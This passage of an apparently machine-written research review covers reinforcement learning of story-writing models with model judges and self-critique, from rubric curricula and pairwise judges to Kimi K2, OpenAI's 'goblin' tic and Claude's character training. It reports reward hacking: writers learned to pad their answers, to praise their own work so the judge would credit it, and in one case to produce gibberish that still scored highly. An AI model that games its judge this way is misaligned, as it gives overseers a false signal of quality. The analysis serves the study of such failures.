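which is exactly the group average, so training neither encourages nor discourages it. At step 50, when only the first criterion counted, the same story would have earned 0.86. By step 1,200, following the prompt has only about 4% of the weight.

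Judging each criterion separately shows the writer more clearly what to improve. If a judge gives one overall verdict based on 13 equally weighted criteria, plot has a weight of 1/13. Motwani and colleagues show that the information the verdict provides about plot shrinks with the square of that weight. For two closely matched stories, it is 1/169 of what a comparison on plot alone would provide. This matters only if the writer needs to learn about plot in particular, since the verdict still measures overall quality.

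### Why one criterion stops working

Motwani and colleagues based the timetable on a test in which they trained several models for 200 steps, each on a single fixed criterion. The models kept improving on their own criterion, but overall story quality peaked at around step 100 and then declined. For example, a model trained only on plot could keep improving its plots while its stories became worse to read.

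Their theory suggests what goes wrong. It considers an idealised update that multiplies each story's probability by e^(βR), where R is its win rate against the writer's current output and β sets the size of the update. For a small update, the average quality of the stories changes by about

(β/2) × gap,

where the gap is the expected gain in quality from letting the judge choose between two drafts. If that choice gains 2 points out of 100 and β is 0.1, one update raises average quality by about 0.1 points.

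By this formula, progress stops when the gap reaches zero, and quality falls when the gap turns negative, which is the reward-hacking case.

With several criteria, the gap in the formula becomes the weighted average of their gaps. Suppose the old criteria have an average gap of −1 point and a new one has a gap of +2. If the new one gets half the weight, the average is +0.5 and the stories still improve. A new criterion can therefore outweigh the harm from old ones without fixing them. The loop also needs a steady supply of new criteria. Training ended just as the thirteenth had completed its 100 steps, so the experiment does not show what would have happened next.

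### The fixed-rubric baseline

As a baseline, Motwani and colleagues trained the same model with absolute scores from a fixed rubric. They don't explicitly name the judge, but they use one of the baseline's stories to illustrate models trained on a "self-verification signal", which implies that Qwen3-4B judged its own work here too.

The baseline's reward rose almost to its maximum, but its win rate against the original model did not consistently improve. A badly chosen learning rate is unlikely to be the cause, since the reported result is the best from nine learning rates.

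Its writing also became more repetitive. On a measure of repeated phrases, the original model scored 11.5, the baseline 13.6 and the model trained with the changing rubric 7.5. This fits its larger loss of entropy (a final ratio of 0.73, against 0.93 for the full method). Some of its stories contained stray foreign-language tokens, and in one, a garbled string replaced the name of a reporter's newspaper.

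In a version with pairwise comparisons but a fixed rubric, entropy still fell to 83% of its starting value within 300 steps, so Motwani and colleagues attribute much of the preserved variety to the changing criteria.

### What the readers preferred

The three annotators preferred the trained model's stories 70.5% of the time. They did not know which model had written each story, and they saw the stories in random order. All three chose the same story in 70.8% of cases, and their agreement beyond chance was moderate (0.55, where 1 is perfect). They showed no significant preference for longer stories.

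The trained model won between 65% and 67% of the judgments on originality, plot, creativity, development and following the prompt. Its lowest win rate was 61.5%, on coherence. An improvement this broad is hard to explain as a single trick that appealed to the frozen judge.

The published examples are less impressive. Both stories from the trained model end by stating a moral, although the reward had included a criterion for thematic subtlety, which penalises moralising conclusions, for 700 steps. One, about a former hacker on a first date, concludes that his work means "not just finding the holes, but learning to build something stronger from them". The original model's versions also moralise. Two examples are weak evidence, but they suggest that adding a criterion does not help much if the judge fails to detect violations of it.

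#### Where the model judges disagree

Three models from other developers also assessed the stories on Creative Writing Bench, a public benchmark. Each model scored individual stories on a 100-point rubric and separately compared stories in pairs.

| Judge | Rubric score before | Rubric score after | Wins against the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45.4 | 50.1 | 69.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.2 | 58.1 | 65.4% |
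| Claude 4.5 Opus | 40.8 | 40.0 | 59.2% |

Claude usually preferred the trained model's story when it saw both, and its Elo rating for the model, which is based on pairwise results, rose from 1,000 to 1,105. But the average score it gave the model fell slightly, by 0.8 points, which may be noise. A study that used only Claude's scores would have found no improvement, even though Claude's comparisons showed a modest one.

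Larger models benefited more from the method. In pairwise comparisons judged by GPT-5.2, the trained models' win rate over their original versions ranged from 54.6% at 0.6 billion parameters to 75.2% at 14 billion. Both the writer and the judge were larger in the larger runs, so either could explain the difference. Before training, the 4B model lost 88% of its comparisons with an untrained 8B model, and after training it still lost 60%.

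### Which parts of the method mattered

Motwani and colleagues tested the two main components separately. The table shows how often each version beat the original model, with GPT-5.2 as the judge. In each cell, the first figure is for FictionBench (another set of prompts) and the second is for Creative Writing Bench.

| | Absolute scores | Pairwise comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric | 57.5% / 61.1% | 69.6% / 68.2% |
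| Changing rubric | 55.7% / 61.4% | 73.9% / 69.3% |

Pairwise comparison accounts for most of the gain, adding 7 to 18 points. The changing rubric adds at most 4 points, and almost nothing when used with absolute scores. Each FictionBench result rests on only 40 pairs of stories, so the standard error could be as high as 7 points and small differences mean little. GPT-5.2 judged every pair seven times, which reduces noise in its verdicts but not the error from having so few stories.

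The changing rubric's gains look much larger in the Elo ratings on Creative Writing Bench. With pairwise comparisons, it raised the rating from 1,195 to 1,577. But these ratings are hard to reconcile with the direct comparisons. One run with the criteria in a random order reached 1,638. Under the standard Elo formula, the model from this run should beat the original model 97.5% of the time, but it won 51.4% of the time. The benchmark also bases its ratings on victory margins and results against other models, so they should not be read as direct win rates.

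The results for random orders also only partly support the claim that any order works. Motwani and colleagues point out that three random orders won 74 to 81% of comparisons on FictionBench, at least as many as their own order did. But on Creative Writing Bench, the same three runs won 51%, 62% and 72%. Either the order matters for some prompts or the results vary widely between runs.

Two attempts to restrain or diversify the writer reduced its win rate:

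- Adding a KL penalty, which keeps the writer close to the original model, lowered the FictionBench result from 73.9% to 50.5%. This is no better than the untrained model, so the penalty that protects against reward hacking also seems to have prevented most of the improvement.
- Adding a bonus for stories that differed from the others in their group lowered it to 60.0%. Variety may be worth having, but this judge did not prefer the stories that resulted.

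The changing rubric mattered more for medical advice. On HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations, using absolute scores with a fixed rubric improved the model's result by 8.3%, and with a changing rubric by 13.4%. The full method improved it by 14.6%. Motwani and colleagues attribute the difference to how easily the criteria can be checked. A judge can verify whether an answer lists a drug's side effects, so it can score the answer reliably without seeing another one. A story's emotional resonance is much easier to judge by comparing it with another story.

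### Padding, self-praise and gibberish

Writing models still find ways to raise their scores without writing better when the judge is a separate model. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-32B-Base mainly on Chinese writing tasks and compared two judges, both separate models trained on the company's own preference data. One gave each text a single score. The other, which started from the same base model as the writer, critiqued two texts and scored them against each other.

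The writer trained on single scores learned to pad its answers and to explain how good they were. Its responses averaged 1,872 units, of which 417 were unnecessary explanation. With the pairwise judge, the average fell to 1,292, with 58 of explanation. The habit did not disappear, as an example from a related pair of models shows. A user asks for a farewell card for a cat of 15 years. The model trained on single scores writes four cards and adds notes on how they deepen the emotion. The one trained with the pairwise judge writes a single card but still adds five design notes.

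Self-praise works because the judge reads the writer's claims about the text as part of the text, as it did with the stock assurances in the mathematics experiments.

Some of the first writer's responses eventually became unreadable. Yet it scored 8.87 out of 10 on WritingBench, a public benchmark graded by another model, higher than any other model Jia and colleagues tested, including DeepSeek-R1. Their own evaluation model, trained on preferences for the test prompts, gave it 2.83, compared with 3.84 for the writer trained with the pairwise judge. A judge outside the training loop can therefore share the training judge's weaknesses.

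The single-score judge had been more accurate beforehand, agreeing with the preference labels on 64.7% of cultural and creative writing pairs, compared with 57.5% for the pairwise judge. Accuracy on finished texts therefore did not predict which judge would be harder for the writing model to exploit during training. However, the training algorithm changed along with the judge, so the comparison doesn't isolate the judge's effect.

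The difference between the final systems was also smaller in human ratings than in automatic scores. Across 166 prompts, raters preferred the model trained with the pairwise judge 28 times, the one trained with the single-score judge 18 times, and neither 120 times. The gap between 28 and 18 could easily be due to chance. Both models had already had supervised training on example responses, which may have protected them from the worst failures.

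#### Rules that overrule the judge

*UniCreative* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) dealt with length directly. The judge was a separate Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on preferences for stories and greetings and then frozen. It wrote new criteria for each request, such as atmosphere for a frightening story or warmth for a greeting card, then compared each of the writing model's six drafts with another draft chosen at random. Each draft scored 2 points for a win and −2 for a loss.

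Writers tended to drift in length, making long stories too short and short greetings too long. The reward therefore included a penalty of up to 5 points for unsuitable length. It also deducted 5 points if a long piece had no plan or a short piece had one.

These rules can outweigh the judge's taste. A greeting that wins its comparison but incurs the full length penalty scores −3 points, less than a losing greeting of acceptable length. On the automatic tests, the 8B writer's share of greetings rated excellent rose from 68.0% to 93.6%, and its average on WritingBench rose from 77.1 to 82.4.

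The writer became better at deciding when to plan, but the reward explicitly penalised the wrong decision. The improvement is therefore better described as a rule the larger models learned than as "emergent", the term Wei and colleagues use. It provides little evidence about whether good working habits develop from a judge's preferences alone.

### Competing with old drafts

In the story-writing loop, each draft is compared with others from the current writer, so the standard rises as the writer improves. In *Writing-RL*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) tested comparison with fixed texts instead. They trained a 7B writer on long-form tasks such as reports and stories, with Qwen-Plus, a separate general-purpose model, as the judge. Each new text earned 1 point for beating a reference text, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss.

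When the references were the writer's own early outputs, the writer soon won nearly every comparison and the reward stopped rising. This is a kind of lock-in, but it happens because the references are easy to beat, so it doesn't mean that the writer's preferences have settled.

The saturation did little measurable harm. The table shows WritingBench scores after training with different fixed references.

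| Source of the reference texts | Score |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 83.7 |
| Writer's own early outputs | 86.8 |
| Qwen-Plus | 87.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.2 |
| Best available text for each prompt | 82.5 |

The difference in score between using the writer's own outputs as references and using Qwen-Plus's is smaller than the variation between evaluation runs. The best references gave the worst result and left the writer below its starting score. Lei and colleagues explain that the writer rarely won at first, so it received too few rewards to learn reliably. References that are far too good are apparently a bigger problem than references that become too easy to beat.

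Their solution gives each prompt a set of references from several models, ordered by quality. Once the writer beats one, it is compared with a slightly better one. This schedule raised the average over three benchmarks to 84.5, from 83.4 without any schedule. Replacing Qwen-Plus with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge gave almost the same average, 84.3. The gain therefore doesn't depend on the quirks of one judge, though the two judges may have similar tastes.

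The references also bring outside information into the loop. No result could show that the 7B model can improve using only its own taste, because a stronger model judges every comparison and other models write most of the references the 7B model has to beat.

### A judge trained by screenwriters

The clearest evidence that a better judge produces better stories comes from a loop that relied heavily on outside help. In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained a separate judge on more than 4,000 pairs of stories labelled by professional screenwriters, plus pairs on which several strong models agreed regardless of which story came first. The judge, based on Qwen2.5, wrote an analysis of both stories before choosing one.

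On 500 new pairs, the largest version agreed with screenwriters 68.3% of the time, compared with 62.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 54.1% for a judge of the same size that only output a score.

The writer was a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model already trained on a large collection of fiction. People compared its stories with those of other systems on 300 prompts. They preferred the version trained by reinforcement learning with the new judge in 72.4% of comparisons and the version from before this training in 17.5%, with the rest tied. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the new version won 59.1% of comparisons and lost 25.4%.

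In another test, Li and colleagues kept the training method the same and swapped in the judge that only output a score. People preferred the stories from the model trained with the new judge 62.7% of the time. Unlike the comparison in *Writing-Zero*, this test changed only the judge, so it is more likely that the judge caused the difference in the stories. The improvement still reflects the taste of particular screenwriters and of the models that supplied the extra labels. Li and colleagues acknowledge that other readers and cultures may not share that taste.

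### What a frozen judge can show about taste

Rubric Curriculum RL had a long, successful run, but its judge was a frozen copy that could not have drifted, so the run is not evidence that a model's taste remains stable under self-reward. The judges in the other main experiments were also either trained beforehand or existing models.

| Experiment | Judge | Main outside information |
|---|---|---|
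| Motwani and colleagues | Frozen copy of the writer's starting model | Thirteen human-written criteria |
| Their fixed-rubric baseline | Apparently the model itself | Human-written criteria |
| Jia and colleagues | Separate model, trained from the writer's base model | Company preference data |
| Lei and colleagues | Separate general-purpose model | Reference texts, mostly from stronger models |
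| Wei and colleagues | Separate frozen model | Preference data, with rules for length and planning |
| Li and colleagues | Separate model | Screenwriters' choices and other models' verdicts |

These experiments therefore test how long a model can train as a writer under a fixed taste before its work gets worse. Qwen3-4B lasted about 100 steps with an unchanging criterion, and at least 1,300 when new criteria arrived on schedule.

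Even the second figure needs caution, because the learning rate followed a cosine schedule, which normally falls to zero by the last step. If it did so here, the rate was down to about 14% of its peak at step 1,000 and below 2% when originality was added at step 1,200, so the writer could hardly have changed during the last hundred steps. The absence of a late decline is therefore weaker evidence of stability than the number of steps suggests.

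The preferences guiding the writer also changed throughout the run, even though the judge's weights did not. If one story followed its prompt closely and another had better characters, the first would earn the higher reward at step 50, but the second could easily earn it at step 250. People had planned these changes in advance, and the single-criterion test suggests that the writer would have deteriorated without them. If anything, this is evidence that a small model's fixed taste is not enough to guide a long loop.

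Motwani and colleagues measured the trained writer's stories but did not report how it would judge other people's, so it is unclear whether training changed its taste. Its entropy stayed nearly constant, but that does not show that its taste did. Comparing its choices with the frozen copy's on a fixed set of story pairs would settle the question. If the choices rarely differed, the writer would have gained skill without changing its taste. If they often differed, a second run with the trained writer as judge would train toward different preferences from the first, even with the same thirteen criteria.

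## Observations from released models

Companies also use model judgments to train the models they release, sometimes with the model judging itself. They publish fewer details than academic researchers, but their models go through many rounds of training and reach millions of readers. A habit too slight to notice in a short experiment can become obvious after several releases.

### How goblins spread through OpenAI's models

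In November 2025, soon after the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the investigation that followed. A safety researcher had noticed a few "goblins" and "gremlins" in the model's metaphors and asked colleagues to check those words too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases did not seem alarming at the time.

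The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time the company found that mentions of "goblin" were concentrated in one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose for the model. This personality, called "Nerdy", came with standing instructions to be playful and undercut pretension. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so the average Nerdy response had about 78 times as many mentions as the average response elsewhere.

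The instructions could explain some of this difference, so the investigators looked for a cause in the training. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained the creature words with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin". This figure counts datasets, so it doesn't show how strong the preference was. But the preference need not have been strong, because Ferbach and colleagues proved that even a slight one can take over a model's output if selection continues for long enough.

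Comparing outputs for the same task controls for the task, but not for other differences between the outputs. A response that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout, and the reward may have favoured the playfulness rather than the word. OpenAI does not report replacing each "goblin" with an ordinary word and scoring the text again, which would separate the two explanations.

#### From one personality to every setting

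The company gave this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. But as training continued, creature words became more common both with and without those instructions, and by nearly the same proportion. If mentions tripled with the instructions, for example, they roughly tripled without them too, from a much lower starting point. The same weights produce both kinds of response, so a habit learned in one setting can appear in another.

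The company then reused some of the model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which made the model even more likely to produce the creature words. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". In the same data, "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had also become verbal tics, while most uses of "frog" were justified.

Selection and retraining therefore reinforced each other. Retraining on unselected outputs tends to eliminate rare expressions, but here a reward had already made one common enough to survive and spread.

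#### The repairs and GPT-5.5

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking used the creature words less afterwards. If former Nerdy users then received ordinary responses, the figures above imply that mentions of "goblin" would fall by about two-thirds. The company also removed the reward that favoured the creatures and filtered training data containing creature words.

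These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before the investigators found the cause. GPT-5.5 never launched with a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Employees noticed the habit as soon as they tested the model in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction there to suppress it. The instruction changes what the model writes without changing its weights, so the underlying habit remains. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the model to mention goblins.

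OpenAI does not specify whether GPT-5.5's own reinforcement learning still included the old reward. The reused data and the reward may both have contributed to the habit, so GPT-5.5 does not establish that reused data alone can sustain a habit after its reward is removed.

The case is also weak evidence about self-evaluation. OpenAI does not identify what assigned the Nerdy reward, which could have been a copy of the model, a separate judge or a reward model trained on human ratings. The case shows how reward and data reuse can amplify a quirk, whatever the source of the initial preference. There is also no report of how the later models judged other texts, so we don't know whether they came to prefer writing that mentions goblins or only to produce more of it.

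The model's outputs drifted, but it is less clear whether they also degenerated, because a single use of "little goblin" could be harmless or even charming. The habit lasted through several releases partly because it did not cause a sudden drop on any test. People noticed it by reading many responses.

### Kimi K2's self-critique reward

Kimi K2, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, judged its own work during training. Its technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025) by the Kimi Team, describes a "self-critique rubric reward" for tasks without checkable answers, including creative writing.

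The critic did not start from its own opinions alone. Before reinforcement learning, the developers trained the model to judge using a mixture of public and in-house preference data. In the loop itself, the model writes several responses to a prompt and then, as critic, compares them in pairs to rank them. Three kinds of rubric guide the comparisons:

- **Core rubrics** describe the general qualities Moonshot wants: clarity and relevance, fluent and engaging conversation, and an objective tone that avoids flattery.
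- **Prescriptive rubrics** are rules against known tricks. A response must not open by praising the user or the question, and must not explain why it is a good response.
- **Human-annotated rubrics** are criteria that the company's data team wrote for particular kinds of request.

The rule against explaining a response's merits addresses the self-praise that Jia and colleagues found in their writing model.

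None of the published rubrics mentions plot, voice or originality. The one on clarity recommends brief paragraphs and compact lists, which would suit few stories. *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better*, a commentary on the method, notes that Moonshot did not share the human-annotated rubrics. When the critic ranks two stories, its choice must therefore depend largely on those unpublished rubrics or on its own taste. Its taste can affect the ranking because the critic can weigh the non-mandatory rubrics against its "internal priors".

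#### Updating the judge with checkable answers

Kimi K2's critic is updated during training, unlike the frozen copy that acts as judge in the story-writing loop of Motwani and colleagues. During reinforcement learning, the model also attempts tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and programming, and the developers continuously train the critic on these attempts and their outcomes. In the release announcement, they describe this as using verifiable rewards to improve estimates of non-verifiable ones.

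The method assumes that becoming a better judge of mathematics makes a model a better judge of stories. This is plausible for some faults, since a critic that has learned to reject confident but wrong solutions might also detect when a story contradicts itself or ignores its prompt. Correct proofs seem less likely to teach it which of two good endings is better. In the experiment by Rentschler and Roberts, the true answers that stabilised training were for the same kind of problem the judge was grading.

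Checkable tasks may therefore prevent some errors but still let the critic's literary taste drift. The developers say the critic recalibrates its standards in step with the writer. This could help it keep distinguishing between drafts as they improve, but it could also lead it to accept the writer's new habits.

#### Other limits on the loop

As in the idealised loop of Fu and colleagues, the training objective restrains each update but not the total change. For a response y to a prompt x, training minimises the average of

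(r(x, y) − r̄(x) − τ · log(π(y|x) / π_old(y|x)))².

Here r is the response's reward, r̄ is the average reward for the group, π is the model being trained and π_old is the model from the previous iteration. The constant τ controls how far the model can move. The expression is zero when the new probability equals the old one multiplied by e^((r − r̄)/τ), so responses with above-average rewards become more likely.

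If τ is 0.5 and the critic consistently rewards one style 0.1 more than another, each ideal update multiplies the first style's odds against the second by e^0.2, or about 1.22. After ten updates, the odds are about 7.4 times what they were.

Other parts of the training could limit the total change. The developers mixed hand-selected, high-quality examples into reinforcement learning to keep the model from forgetting them, and these examples provide reference data from outside the loop. They also penalised responses that exceeded a length limit set for each type of task. For creative writing, they began with a high sampling temperature so that the model was less likely to settle too early on a poor strategy, then lowered it as training went on. The lower temperature makes the final outputs more consistent but could make them less varied. The report does not measure the variety of the model's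 stories.

#### The creative-writing result

Kimi K2 did very well on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2.0, a benchmark of open-ended prompts. The table shows the win rates that *Kimi K2* reports for creative writing and for the benchmark's general hard prompts.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 85.0% | 54.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.8% | 48.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 68.5% | 59.7% |
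| GPT-4.1 | 61.5% | 51.7% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 59.8% | 39.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 59.3% | 39.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.6% | 51.6% |

An unnamed language model judged these comparisons. It may share the critic's weaknesses, as a benchmark's judge did in the experiment by Jia and colleagues, so the 85% figure does not establish that readers would like the stories.

On 17 July 2025, Kimi K2 ranked fifth overall and first among open models on the LMSYS Arena leaderboard, after more than 3,000 blind votes by users. This makes it very unlikely that the model had collapsed into gibberish or obvious padding, but the votes covered prompts of all kinds, so the ranking does not measure how much people liked its fiction.

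It is also unclear whether self-judgment caused the strong result, because the developers report no comparison between Kimi K2 with and without the self-critique reward, or between a frozen critic and an updated one. They did run comparisons for several other parts of the design. For example, they tested whether rephrasing the pretraining data helped the model learn facts, and trained two small models to check that a change to the optimiser did no harm. The model's pretraining, its fine-tuning data or the unpublished rubrics might account for most of its lead in creative writing.

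#### A preference for confidence

The developers acknowledge that their rubrics may favour responses that sound confident, even when the question is ambiguous. The rules penalise hedges such as "I might be wrong", and the core rubrics reward a single clear answer when the user asks for a recommendation. The model may therefore overstate its certainty. The developers call this a potential side effect and do not measure how often it happens.

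Neither of the two published prescriptive rubrics contains the rule against hedging, so either the published list is incomplete or the critic applies those rubrics more broadly than their wording suggests. If it applies them more broadly, it could enforce a taste that nobody had written down. A critic that prefers clarity and certainty might also mark down fiction with an ambiguous ending or an unreliable narrator, though the report gives no evidence on this.

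#### What later Kimi reports add

*Kimi K2.5* (2026) extends the method from conversation to coding, search and the creation of documents and other artifacts. The developers used generative reward models, which are language models that evaluate work in detail, to assess qualities including helpfulness, appropriate detail and the "aesthetic quality of generated artifacts". The section on reinforcement learning does not specify whether the model in training still acts as its own judge.

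The developers also used several rubrics for different kinds of task, to reduce reward hacking and "overfitting to a single preference signal". They evidently considered a single taste risky. But if stories have one rubric and websites another, every story is still judged by the same taste. As with Kimi K2, the account of the method includes no comparison that isolates its effect.

The abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026), about a 2.8-trillion-parameter successor, highlights reinforcement learning across general, agentic and coding domains without mentioning self-judgment.

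### Character training at Anthropic

*Claude's Character* (2024) describes how Anthropic also used self-judgment to shape Claude 3's personality. The method was a variant of constitutional AI, in which a model judges responses against written principles.

Researchers began by listing traits they wanted, such as a willingness to consider many perspectives while still disagreeing with views that seem unethical or mistaken. The rest of the process relied on Claude:

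1. Claude wrote messages that a person might send and that were relevant to a trait.
2. Claude read the traits and wrote several responses to each message.
3. Claude ranked its responses by how well they fitted the character.
4. Anthropic trained a preference model on the rankings and used it to teach Claude the traits.

In an interview that Lambert quotes, Amanda Askell, who worked on the traits, likened this to constitutional AI "without any human data". But people still supplied the traits, and Anthropic describes the work as fairly hands-on, with researchers closely checking how each trait changed the model's behaviour. Those checks could catch a bad habit that the rankings rewarded.

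Claude ranks responses by how well they fit a stated trait, which is a narrower judgment than choosing the better text overall. Its own taste still matters when the trait is open to interpretation. For example, if Claude took "curious" to mean ending every answer with a question, the preference model would learn to reward that. A person reading hundreds of responses would notice this kind of mistake more easily than Claude would.

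Anthropic reports that many people found Claude 3 more engaging and interesting, and suggests that character training might be partly responsible. It does not compare Claude 3 with a version that skipped this training. Engagement was not the main goal, and Anthropic warns that an excessive desire to be engaging would be a bad trait. The account covers only one pass through the training process, so it does not show how Claude's preferences would change over repeated passes.

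#### Later accounts and open versions

Later descriptions do not fully match the 2024 one. According to the technology publication Big Technology, Anthropic asks people to write both the messages and the ideal responses, then trains the model on them. Anthropic may have changed its process or may use both methods, or the article may have simplified the process. If people write the responses, this part of the training is ordinary imitation, with no self-judgment. *Character training induces motivation clarification*, a post that tests an open version of the method, notes that the exact details of Anthropic's process, in 2024 and now, are unknown.

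The traits may also take a different form now. The lecture *An Introduction to Character Training* recounts that in late 2025, Claude models began describing a "soul document" that Anthropic had not announced. Anthropic later confirmed that the document existed. It concerns what Claude is trained to be like more than how responses are judged, so it doesn't resolve whether Claude still ranks its own responses.

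Researchers have published an open version of character training that leaves out the self-ranking step. One of them explains in the newsletter Interconnects that a separate model, GLM-4.5-Air, is given a list of traits and generates responses in character, which serve as the preferred responses for DPO. The model in training generates the rejected responses without the list. Supervised fine-tuning follows.

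In this design, how each response was produced determines its label. No judge compares the two, so the response written in character counts as better even if a reader would prefer the other. *Character training induces motivation clarification* applies a similar version to GPT-4.1, where the preferred responses are written with the traits in the prompt and the rejected ones without them. These experiments can show whether a model can learn a character, but not whether its own rankings would keep that character stable.

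### What a comparison run would add

Developers' reports show that companies have used self-judgment to train large, popular models, and that models trained this way can perform well. The reports are less informative about how often such training fails. A company whose loop produced repetitive or unreadable text would probably fix or abandon it before release, so released models are mostly the successes. OpenAI's goblins are an exception because the fault was mild enough to go unnoticed at first.

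Moonshot released the weights of the base and finished versions of Kimi K2, so outside researchers with enough computing power could compare the two models' choices on the same pairs of stories. But any difference would combine the effects of supervised fine-tuning, checkable tasks and self-critique. Separating these effects requires a copy of the model from just before reinforcement learning, which the release did not include.

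Moonshot could train three models from that copy on the same prompts: one without the self-critique reward, one with a frozen critic and one with an updated critic. Blind ratings by readers would show whether self-judgment improved the stories. Testing the critics on a fixed set of story pairs throughout training would show whether their taste changed.

For character training, the simplest control is to keep Claude's responses but shuffle its rankings before training the preference model. A model trained on the shuffled rankings would have seen the same number of comparisons of the same texts, so any consistent difference in character would come from Claude's judgments.

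Reward and data reuse may both have contributed to the goblin habit, so a test would need to vary both. OpenAI could train four versions of a smaller model, with and without the Nerdy reward and with and without creature words in the fine-tuning data. If goblin mentions returned in the version trained on creature words without the reward, reused outputs would be enough to sustain the habit. If they appeared only when both were present, removing either one would stop it.
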